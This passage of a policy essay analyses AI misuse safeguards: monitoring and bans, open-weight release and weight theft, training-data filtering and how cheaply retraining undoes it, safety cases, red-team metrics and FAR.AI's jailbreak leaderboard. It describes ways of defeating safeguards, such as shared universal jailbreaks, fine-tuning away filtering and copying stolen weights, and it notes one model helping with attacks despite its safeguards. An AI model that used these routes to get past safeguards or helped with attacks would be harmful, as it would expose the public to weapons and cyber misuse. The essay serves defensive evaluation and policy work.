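Monitoring also tends to take on more purposes over time. The September report covers hacking and biology, but also fraud, political influence and rivals who copy Claude. One of the influence operations belonged to an opposition movement in exile. People who accept scanning to prevent a biological attack haven't necessarily accepted the scanning of political writing, or scanning to protect a company's commercial position.

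Mistaken bans are hard to challenge. AppleInsider.ru's *За что на самом деле блокируют в Claude* describes a writer whose account Anthropic suspended for "unusual activity" and whose appeal it rejected within three days. This is only one anecdote, but outsiders have little other evidence when a provider won't explain its bans. If skilled attackers move to unmonitored services, providers will mainly be monitoring other users.

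Some of these points have good answers. Banks scan payments for fraud without asking a judge, and an automated scan doesn't show a conversation to anyone unless it raises a flag. Without monitoring, providers would have to refuse more cyber requests or check more people's identity, which would also burden innocent users. The privacy of attack victims matters too. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform alone, including people's political opinions.

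The objection rules out a general duty to read and keep everything, but not monitoring aimed at cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. A law requiring such monitoring should let providers use the data only to prevent serious misuse, and should require a court order before they give conversations to the police, except in an emergency. Banned users, like rejected applicants for trusted access, should get a reason and an independent review. Providers should also have to publish how many accounts they banned and how many they later restored, since threat reports rarely mention customers banned by mistake.

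## Open-weight models and stolen weights

Filters, monitoring and bans depend on the provider keeping control of the weights. A safeguard can therefore keep working after the weights are published or stolen only if it is built into the model beforehand.

### What still works once the weights are out

| Control | After someone holds the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Work only if the holder chooses to run them |
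| Monitoring and bans | Gone, because there is no account |
| Tiers of access | Gone, because every holder has the whole model |
| Refusal training | Still in the model, but further training can undo it |
| Filtering of the training data | Still in the model, and harder to undo |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer's loss of control is permanent. However, many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts. These controls deter casual misusers, but determined ones can download the weights instead.

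### Testing a model that nobody can recall

Because users can remove the safeguards, the developer has to test the model without them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assessed how well it would resist tampering. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI concluded that the release could make new biological capabilities available. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, so the addition was probably small.

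Zhang argues that results like these mean little unless the developer specifies which attackers it has in mind. He compared the safety policies of twelve companies. The startup Magic describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million. Others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and three describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published almost nothing on the subject.

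Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, with four or five levels for each:

- skill in using and altering AI models
- existing knowledge of the harmful field
- organisation, from one person to a large institution
- equipment and facilities
- money
- time

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but little money and little skill with AI. This person already knows the field, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with similar training to plan, rather than using a quiz on biology facts. His other example is a criminal group of five with rented infrastructure, good AI skills and about a week to spend. They know little about their targets, so the test should measure how much faster they learn with the model.

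For open-weight models, the first attribute matters most. People at its upper levels can retrain a model, so a test that uses only ordinary conversation would miss much of what they could do. The profiles would also make two companies' results easier to compare. But Zhang offers no evidence yet that they lead to better decisions, and he calls the highest financial level preliminary because it is based on so few cases. A profile also goes out of date, because the weights stay in circulation while computing gets cheaper and methods improve. A group that can't retrain the model this year may be able to next year.

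### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which amounted to 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage, and removed about 5 per cent of documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

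The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

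Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly disabled the comparison safeguards.

In money, though, 10,000 steps is very little. O'Brien and colleagues' four training attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one attack took roughly

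17 × 2 ÷ 4 = 8.5 chip-hours.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, round this up to 10 and put the cost at about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say the harmless research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and they expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Someone who could assemble it would probably need less help from a model. Filtering therefore seems most useful against novices, who are the main concern in most companies' policies on biological weapons.

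Another gap in filtering, O'Brien and colleagues found, is that a filtered model can still use the missing information when someone supplies it in the prompt. They argue that the model adds little in this case, because a person can find whatever a search tool can. This is only partly convincing, because a model can also explain a paper that a novice wouldn't understand. Another safeguard reduced the problem, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

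### Making the effect last longer

Later researchers have tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. They mostly use medicine as the unwanted subject, because small models know too little about weapons for a test to be informative. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are far larger.

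Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the removed documents to use. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
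|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

A twentyfold improvement sounds better than it is. The model learned from roughly 20 billion tokens, so an attacker needs only about

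2.09 million ÷ 20 billion ≈ 0.01 per cent

as much text to undo the suppression. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model also ended up no worse than the one with token filtering after a longer attack. The trend is more interesting than the result, because the advantage over document filtering was only threefold in the smallest model. If it kept growing, suppression could become a serious obstacle in large models, but nobody knows whether it will.

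*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach, which is to confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training and then delete those parameters. This worked better than filtering when documents were mislabelled. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could use it to get two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

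Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually release such models with open weights. The team trained versions with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded proteins from viruses. These versions were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at the rest. But further training on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

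The excluded sequences were easy to get because most of them are public. The effect of filtering lasts longer when the excluded data are hard to find, so controls on dangerous data would make filtering more effective. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they excluded only some virus families, their models got worse mainly at those families, and what the models had learned about other families didn't make up for the loss.

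### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

None of these experiments tested the filtering of cyber knowledge, so the comparison is an inference. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it seems to work badly for general tendencies, such as producing toxic language, which a model can learn from almost any text.

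Developers can filter much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon out of a model's training data without weakening its other skills. A model can write good software and summarise legal contracts without having read about enhancing viruses. Cyber skill depends much more on ordinary programming. A model that understands how a program manages memory can often work out how the program might fail, and if a developer removed all such material, few programmers would want the model. Developers could still filter out collections of working exploits or accounts of particular attacks. That might slow a novice, but a model that is good at programming could probably reconstruct much of what was missing.

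### How far open-weight models trail

For cyber misuse, the main protection is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated how far two Chinese models lagged behind on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or analysing a program. The second was a set of attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

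| Open-weight model | Separate tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That estimate makes DeepSeek V4-Pro look closer to the leaders than it was on the simulated networks, where it did worse than a model that was already behind them. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the lag in general ability at 4 to 8 months,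 using other organisations' data.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude Opus, which partly compensates for its lower skill.

The lag sets a rough limit on how long restrictions on a hosted model can keep its abilities away from attackers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. If open-weight models followed 4 to 7 months later, they would reach the same level between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict this, because it covers models that caught up with the leading models of February, before the jump. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggests that the newest abilities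 may take longer to spread. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose vetted defenders take one month to find a software flaw using a restricted model, the software's maker takes three to fix it, and customers take two to install the fix. The whole process takes six months. If open-weight models lag the restricted model by seven months, the fix is installed a month before they arrive, but if they lag by four, it is installed two months after. A provider can't do much about the lag, but it can give defenders access sooner, and governments can press companies to install fixes faster.

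Once an open-weight model has the same abilities, restricting the older hosted model protects much less. The restrictions still inconvenience defenders who fail the vetting, so the provider should consider relaxing them. Monitoring is still worthwhile because some attackers will keep using hosted models for convenience. These estimates apply only to cyber. In biology, the small gap OpenAI measured for gpt-oss-120b suggests that restrictions may delay misuse for even less time, at least for the kind of knowledge in that test.

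### The case for and against open release

Supporters of open release say it strengthens defence, because more people can examine systems and find and repair flaws. A small hospital that OpenAI would not approve for its most permissive cyber models can download an open-weight one. The hospital can also keep its patients' data on its own machines, which avoids much of the civil liberties objection to monitoring. AISI adds that users can adapt these models and rely on them, since no provider can change or retire them.

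Open weights also help research by letting outsiders study how a model works internally, which a hosted service rarely allows. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could examine the effects of filtering. Open weights also spread power beyond the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. Supporters argue that a release adds little risk when search engines and similar models already exist.

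Opponents' main argument is that a release is irreversible. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than expected, the provider can restrict it the same day, but copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation. Zhang also doubts the argument about defence. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect against all of them, and organisations are reluctant to use unreliable AI tools on their most important systems. He cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards the view that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Tests can't settle the matter in advance, because they can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026.

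The argument from marginal risk supports releasing a model that is no more dangerous than the models people can already download. It doesn't support the first release of a model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon, because nothing comparable is available. The benefits of that release to research and competition would have to outweigh a danger that nobody could later reduce, and it is hard to see how they could. The case against release is less clear for cyber capabilities, since defenders gain from the same abilities and can repair flaws once they know about them.

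A developer can also release a model in stages. It might offer the model as a hosted service first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if neither stage reveals a serious problem. Staging helps only if the developer is willing to stop the release. In July, AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public, which was due at the end of the month. An earlier test would have been more useful because the developer could still have acted on the result.

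The strongest control is not to publish the weights. According to Zhang, British and American government bodies recognise this as one of the strongest safeguards, but neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it. One company's restraint achieves less if a rival publishes a similar model a few months later, though it still gives defenders those extra months.

### Protecting weights from theft

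A developer that keeps its weights private also has to keep them from being stolen. The best-known scale for this comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. As Zhang summarises it, RAND divides potential thieves into five groups:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity, for example one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
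4. leading state-level hacking organisations in a routine operation
5. the most capable of those organisations in a top-priority operation

RAND's five security levels correspond to these groups. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminals and dishonest employees but not a determined intelligence service. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum close to level 3 but exempts models less capable than an open-weight one.

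Encryption and strict limits on staff access are the obvious precautions against theft. A provider can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second, which is plenty for sending text to users, it would take about 93 days, giving staff far longer to notice.

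Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Zhang quotes, offers a reason not to demand the highest security levels for biological safety. It argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have few resources and are unlikely to be capable of a theft at RAND's third level. An intelligence service could steal the weights, but it has its own scientists and so would gain less from the model. The argument holds only if the thief keeps the weights. If a criminal group sold them or posted them online, people who could never have stolen them would have the model too.

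Theft can therefore turn a closed model into an open one with no lag. In some ways this is worse than a deliberate release. A company that plans to publish a model can filter its training data and test it without safeguards, whereas a company that plans to host it may leave dangerous knowledge in and rely on filters that the thief won't run. If the thief keeps the weights secret, the public gets none of the benefits of openness, and defenders may not know that they need to prepare. Even if the provider discovers the theft, it may not have to report it, because California defines an incident narrowly.

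## Testing whether safeguards withstand attack

A provider that keeps its weights secure still has to find out whether its refusals, filters and account checks would stop someone determined to misuse the model. Test results alone don't settle this. If a red team gets past a filter after 40 hours, the provider must judge whether needing 40 hours would deter the people it worries about.

### Five steps from the UK's AI Security Institute

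In February 2025 AISI published voluntary advice for developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan when to test them again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Many companies' policies tell users not to carry out cyberattacks with the model, but a rule for users can't be true or false. As a first step, AISI wants the company to turn the rule into a claim that testers can try to prove wrong, such as that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. Ideally, the claim would also specify which attackers the company has in mind.

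For the second step, AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful help, safeguards that keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and maintenance measures that keep both working as new jailbreaks appear. The evidence can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of test questions or automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess what the company has gathered.

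The fifth step is the hardest, and the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. The EU's Code of Practice requires more thorough tests of the safeguards a provider relies on most, but it doesn't specify this either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the problem in a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which discusses what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. The post refers to a worked example that AISI researchers wrote with outside colleagues.

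### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could and argues that its safeguards prevent this. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer, which has to show that its model with safeguards adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or financial losses per year.

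The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would probably make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows requests answered against hours spent.

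The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, nobody loses an account. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which comes from a second team that measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks again. If a tester needed 30 hours, triggered five bans and the penalty was ten hours each, the recorded time would be

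30 + (5 × 10) = 80 hours.

The next step turns time into risk. In simplified form, the formula is

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

where the average depends on how long novices persist. The safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If a novice would have reached a certain chance of success after 20 days with the unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice now reaches the same chance after 80.

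Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can make use of three a day, which takes 20 days. The safeguards add a day for each request. Of ten attempts a year, six last at least 20 days and one lasts at least 80. Anyone who gets all 60 answers has a 2 per cent chance of success, and nobody else has any. Apart from the three requests a day, which Clymer and colleagues use as the most a novice would benefit from, these numbers are invented. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

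- 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 without safeguards
- 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 with safeguards

If 0.01 attacks a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguards reduce the model's marginal risk from 0.11 to 0.01 successful attacks a year. The developer multiplies the remaining 0.01 by the harm per attack and compares the result with its limit.

The developer keeps testing after release and promises to bring a rising risk under control within one month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues test whether one month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example it is, because misuse attempts take time and the risk crosses the limit only after three months. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary.

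### The assumption that matters most

The argument depends most on the assumption that attackers will need at least as much time as the red team to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues do a lot to make this plausible. The developer hires people who have a record of defeating safeguards and own no shares in the company. It pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. They can attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real novice would need the answers in a useful order.

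These precautions are convincing for a novice who works alone. But a novice can copy someone else's jailbreak, which reduces the delay to almost nothing and returns the marginal risk in the example to 0.11. If the jailbreak is on a public website, the developer can find it as easily as the novice can. A small group that shares one privately is much harder to detect. In the simulation, the developer has three months before the risk is too high and needs one of them to respond, so the safety case fails if a private jailbreak stays hidden for more than two months.

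The estimate of persistence is almost as important. If three of the ten attempts lasted 80 days instead of one, the marginal risk with safeguards would be 0.05 successful attacks a year, five times as high. Developers estimate persistence by asking experts, who have very few real cases to learn from. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but an assistant known to be helpful might tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

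In the discussion under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about similar models, one reader argued that asking experts directly how much damage they expect would be more informative than modeling it. Experts can account for effects that a simple formula leaves out. For example, the number of attacks might rise sharply once they became profitable, and defenders would respond to their losses. But a direct guess doesn't show how the estimate should change if next month's red team needs ten hours instead of 80. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it seems more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for proving that a risk is below a limit.

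The method works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, when the harm follows within days, or when there are too many routes to it for any set of requests to represent them all. Much cyber misuse has at least one of these features. The method is better suited to a novice's long attempt to make a biological weapon, which usually has none of them.

### Four measures of resistance

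Testers can measure resistance in several ways, and a safeguard may do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it helps a provider judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Whether a new version is better than the last | Depends on which attempts the testers choose |
| Hours or money to first success | Whether an attacker would give up | Depends on the testers' skill and tools |
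| Breadth of a jailbreak | Whether one discovery helps with a whole project | Misses a narrow jailbreak that gets the one answer an attacker lacks |
| Time to repair | How long others can use a discovery | The clock starts only when the provider learns of it |

Time to first success is easy to understand and connects directly to the safety case. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that his team needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards and about seven hours for a model released six months later. The team still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric". An experienced team draws on what it learned from earlier models, so a task that takes it seven hours might take a beginner weeks, or minutes for someone who already has a working jailbreak.

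Testers decide how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal or high-risk. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Anthropic's classifier tests used the same share for a high-risk vulnerability, which had to work on at least six of eight questions. Luck affects that result more than FAR.AI's 54 out of 72 because the sample is much smaller.

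Providers have more control over how quickly they repair a jailbreak than over how ingenious attackers are. A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find and a day to repair may do less harm than one that takes 400 hours to find and works for six months. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. To test whether a repair is more than superficial, they suggest making variations of a known jailbreak and giving each one to a different red-teamer. If most of the variations still work, the developer has blocked only one form of the attack.

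### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Providers test their own safeguards in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the leading models of four companies. The test, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from known components and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. FAR.AI counted how many were universal in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

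| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The lower limit of $14,200 comes from the group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026). That limit is about 245 times the cost for Grok 4.5. The gap matters because attackers can choose the weakest model.

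FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. It requires that no known or easily found combination of common attacks reliably gets a model to give usable help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. Other developers already run defences against these attacks in their products, so a company that fails can't argue that meeting the standard is technically impossible. The test covers only a sample of attacks, so passing it doesn't prove that a model is safe. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI describes the result for the two strongest models as "not a certificate of safety" for this reason.

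Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the findings were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and that jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that the company tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't respond to a journalist's request for comment.

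Shah has a point about severity. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help someone, so a confident but wrong answer could count as a success. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, and they doubt that such errors could explain so large a gap between companies. That seems right for the comparison, though the number of dangerous jailbreaks in any one model is less certain.

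The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so $58 indicates relative difficulty rather than what a criminal would pay. Someone without the tools would have to build them first, while an expert might need fewer attempts.

The grading system also missed 33 per cent of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4 per cent in cyber, based on 600 answers that five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled by hand. If the misses in biology were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The misses can't be perfectly even, because the system recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than finding none in cyber.

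### What a clean result proves

If no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose each attack independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a large n, the solution is very close to

p ≈ 3/n

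because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with one attack in 333 getting through. To lower the bound to one in a million, FAR.AI would have to run three million attacks.

Timm and colleagues estimate that their components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If the 1,000 attacks were an even sample of these, even a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean that as many as 300,000 combinations could work against a model with a perfect score. This figure is rough because their sampling was not perfectly even.

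The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and testers can break that assumption without noticing. Fifty attempts based on the same idea may all fail for the same reason, which would make them closer to one trial than to 50. A company that reports 100,000 failed attempts should therefore also report how different they were from one another.

Real attackers break it in a more dangerous way, because they learn from failure. Compare two people who each make 50 attempts. One picks attacks at random and has a 0.1 per cent chance each time, so the probability of at least one success is

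1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

The other attacker also starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of success but learns enough from each failure to add 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt, reaching 5 per cent on the last. This attacker has about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The figures for both attackers are invented, but they show how a bound from random attacks can be accurate and still badly underestimate the danger from someone who adapts.

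FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker's experience can matter a great deal. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8 to 46 per cent. The expert had no success against the other two models, but 500 failures only bound the success rate at 0.6 per cent, and only for attacks that this one person would choose. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which they plan to add in later versions. A separate tracker by the safety startup Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

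When a provider monitors accounts, an attacker who needs 50 tries to get past a hosted model's safeguards may be banned after 10. A test that leaves out bans can therefore make the model look weaker than it is in practice.

### Who should test, and with what access

A provider's own staff know the system best and can test it before release, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Outsiders can correct for this if they test the company's conclusions. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes this role, in which outsiders use a different method to check the company's safety findings, from one in which they design a test for the company using specialist skills it lacks. Both are useful, but a provider shouldn't present the second as an independent check.

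Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting jailbreaks, bring in many more testers with different ideas. They cost little when nobody succeeds, and most participants are paid only for results, which gives them a good reason to try hard. But an unclaimed bounty proves nothing unless the provider also reports how many skilled people took part and for how long, because the prize may have been too small to attract anyone.

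Someone who finds a jailbreak may also get a better offer elsewhere. Anthropic paid $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak in its ASL-3 programme. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a novice has up to $30,000 to spend, which is enough to outbid Anthropic, as three buyers paying $10,000 each would also do. The developer in their example buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. Because a seller can sell the same text twice, this would take working jailbreaks out of circulation only if the developer also repaired the flaw. It would also reward the people who trade in jailbreaks.

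Outside testers need more than an ordinary account. According to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, they need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune the model, and regular discussions with the company's technical staff. If the safeguarded model gives a useless answer, the safeguard may have worked or the model may not know the subject. Testers can tell which only by comparing that answer with one from the version that doesn't refuse. This matters because a later model will probably know more.

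This access creates a risk, since a tester with an unprotected model is a target for thieves. Few organisations can guard such a model well, which is a reason to leave the deepest tests to government institutes and a few specialists. Even the AI Security Institute still had work to do in October 2026, when it described recent security changes to its own evaluations and what remained to be done.

Testing with ordinary access is still valuable because the company can't refuse permission or choose the tester. It also measures the product that attackers use. FAR.AI could publish unflattering results about Google and xAI partly because it didn't need special access from either company to run the comparison.

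Most testers have some relationship with the companies they assess. FAR.AI had earlier red-teamed GPT-5, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its findings led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One of Nvidia's models came last in Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't soften the results. A provider can make such relationships less worrying by agreeing before the test begins to give up any right to block publication.

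### Publishing results safely

Testers and providers can publish many details of a test without giving attackers a usable method, including the number of testers, the hours they spent, the fields they covered, how they defined success, how many times they succeeded, and whether the provider has fixed the flaws. However, publishing that a model can be attacked with very few resources would show attackers which model to try first.

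FAR.AI dealt with that problem by sending the companies an unredacted report before publishing, so they could correct errors and begin repairs. It removed operational details from the public version and gives the full one on request to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. A fixed period for repairs would be a sensible addition, provided the company can't extend it indefinitely.

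Providers can also let an outsider read material withheld from the public. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its conclusions. SecureBio called the review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Such a reviewer can judge whether the withheld evidence supports the published claim, but can't discover a weakness that the company's own tests missed.

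The need for secrecy doesn't fully explain why some companies publish so little about their safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an earlier critique of four companies' biological safeguards, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of robustness, though neither had published a complete safety case. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. The two companies that disclosed more were also the two whose models withstood FAR.AI's test. With only four companies, that could be a coincidence, but it gives little support to the idea that disclosure weakens a safeguard.

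### Whether companies would train for the pass mark

If a regulator adopted a fixed test such as FAR.AI's standard, which consists of known attacks, companies would prepare for it. A model trained to resist all of those attacks would be safer. But a model could also learn to recognise the test questions while remaining weak against slightly different attacks, and its score would then rise much more than its security.

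Testers can make it harder for providers to fit their safeguards to a known test. Scale AI has published 500 of the more than 1,010 hostile prompts in *Fortress*, and it also uses a private set in its ranking to guard against prompts ending up in training data. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and can draw new combinations from its 100 million for each test. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer trains its safeguards on the red team's requests only through the repair process it also uses after release. A regulator would need all of these precautions and would have to replace its prompts regularly, because a provider can record every prompt that a tester sends to its hosted model.

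A model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score well on a test made up only of harmful requests. Scale AI therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless ones.

How high to set the pass mark is a separate problem. A minimum like FAR.AI's can be the same for every highly capable model because it requires only defences that other companies already use. But a requirement that safeguards withstand a red team for at least 40 hours should vary with what an attacker would gain. Having to spend 40 hours may deter someone if the model would save them a weekend's work, but probably not if it would save them a year's.

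## Measuring how much AI help adds to the risk

A safeguard is justified only if the help it blocks would have made a difference. A filter that withstands a skilled red team for 40 hours may still protect nobody if the attacker could have found equally useful help through a search engine. Uplift studies test whether AI help makes a difference, but they were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one such study among seven leading developers. In that study, Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

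### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

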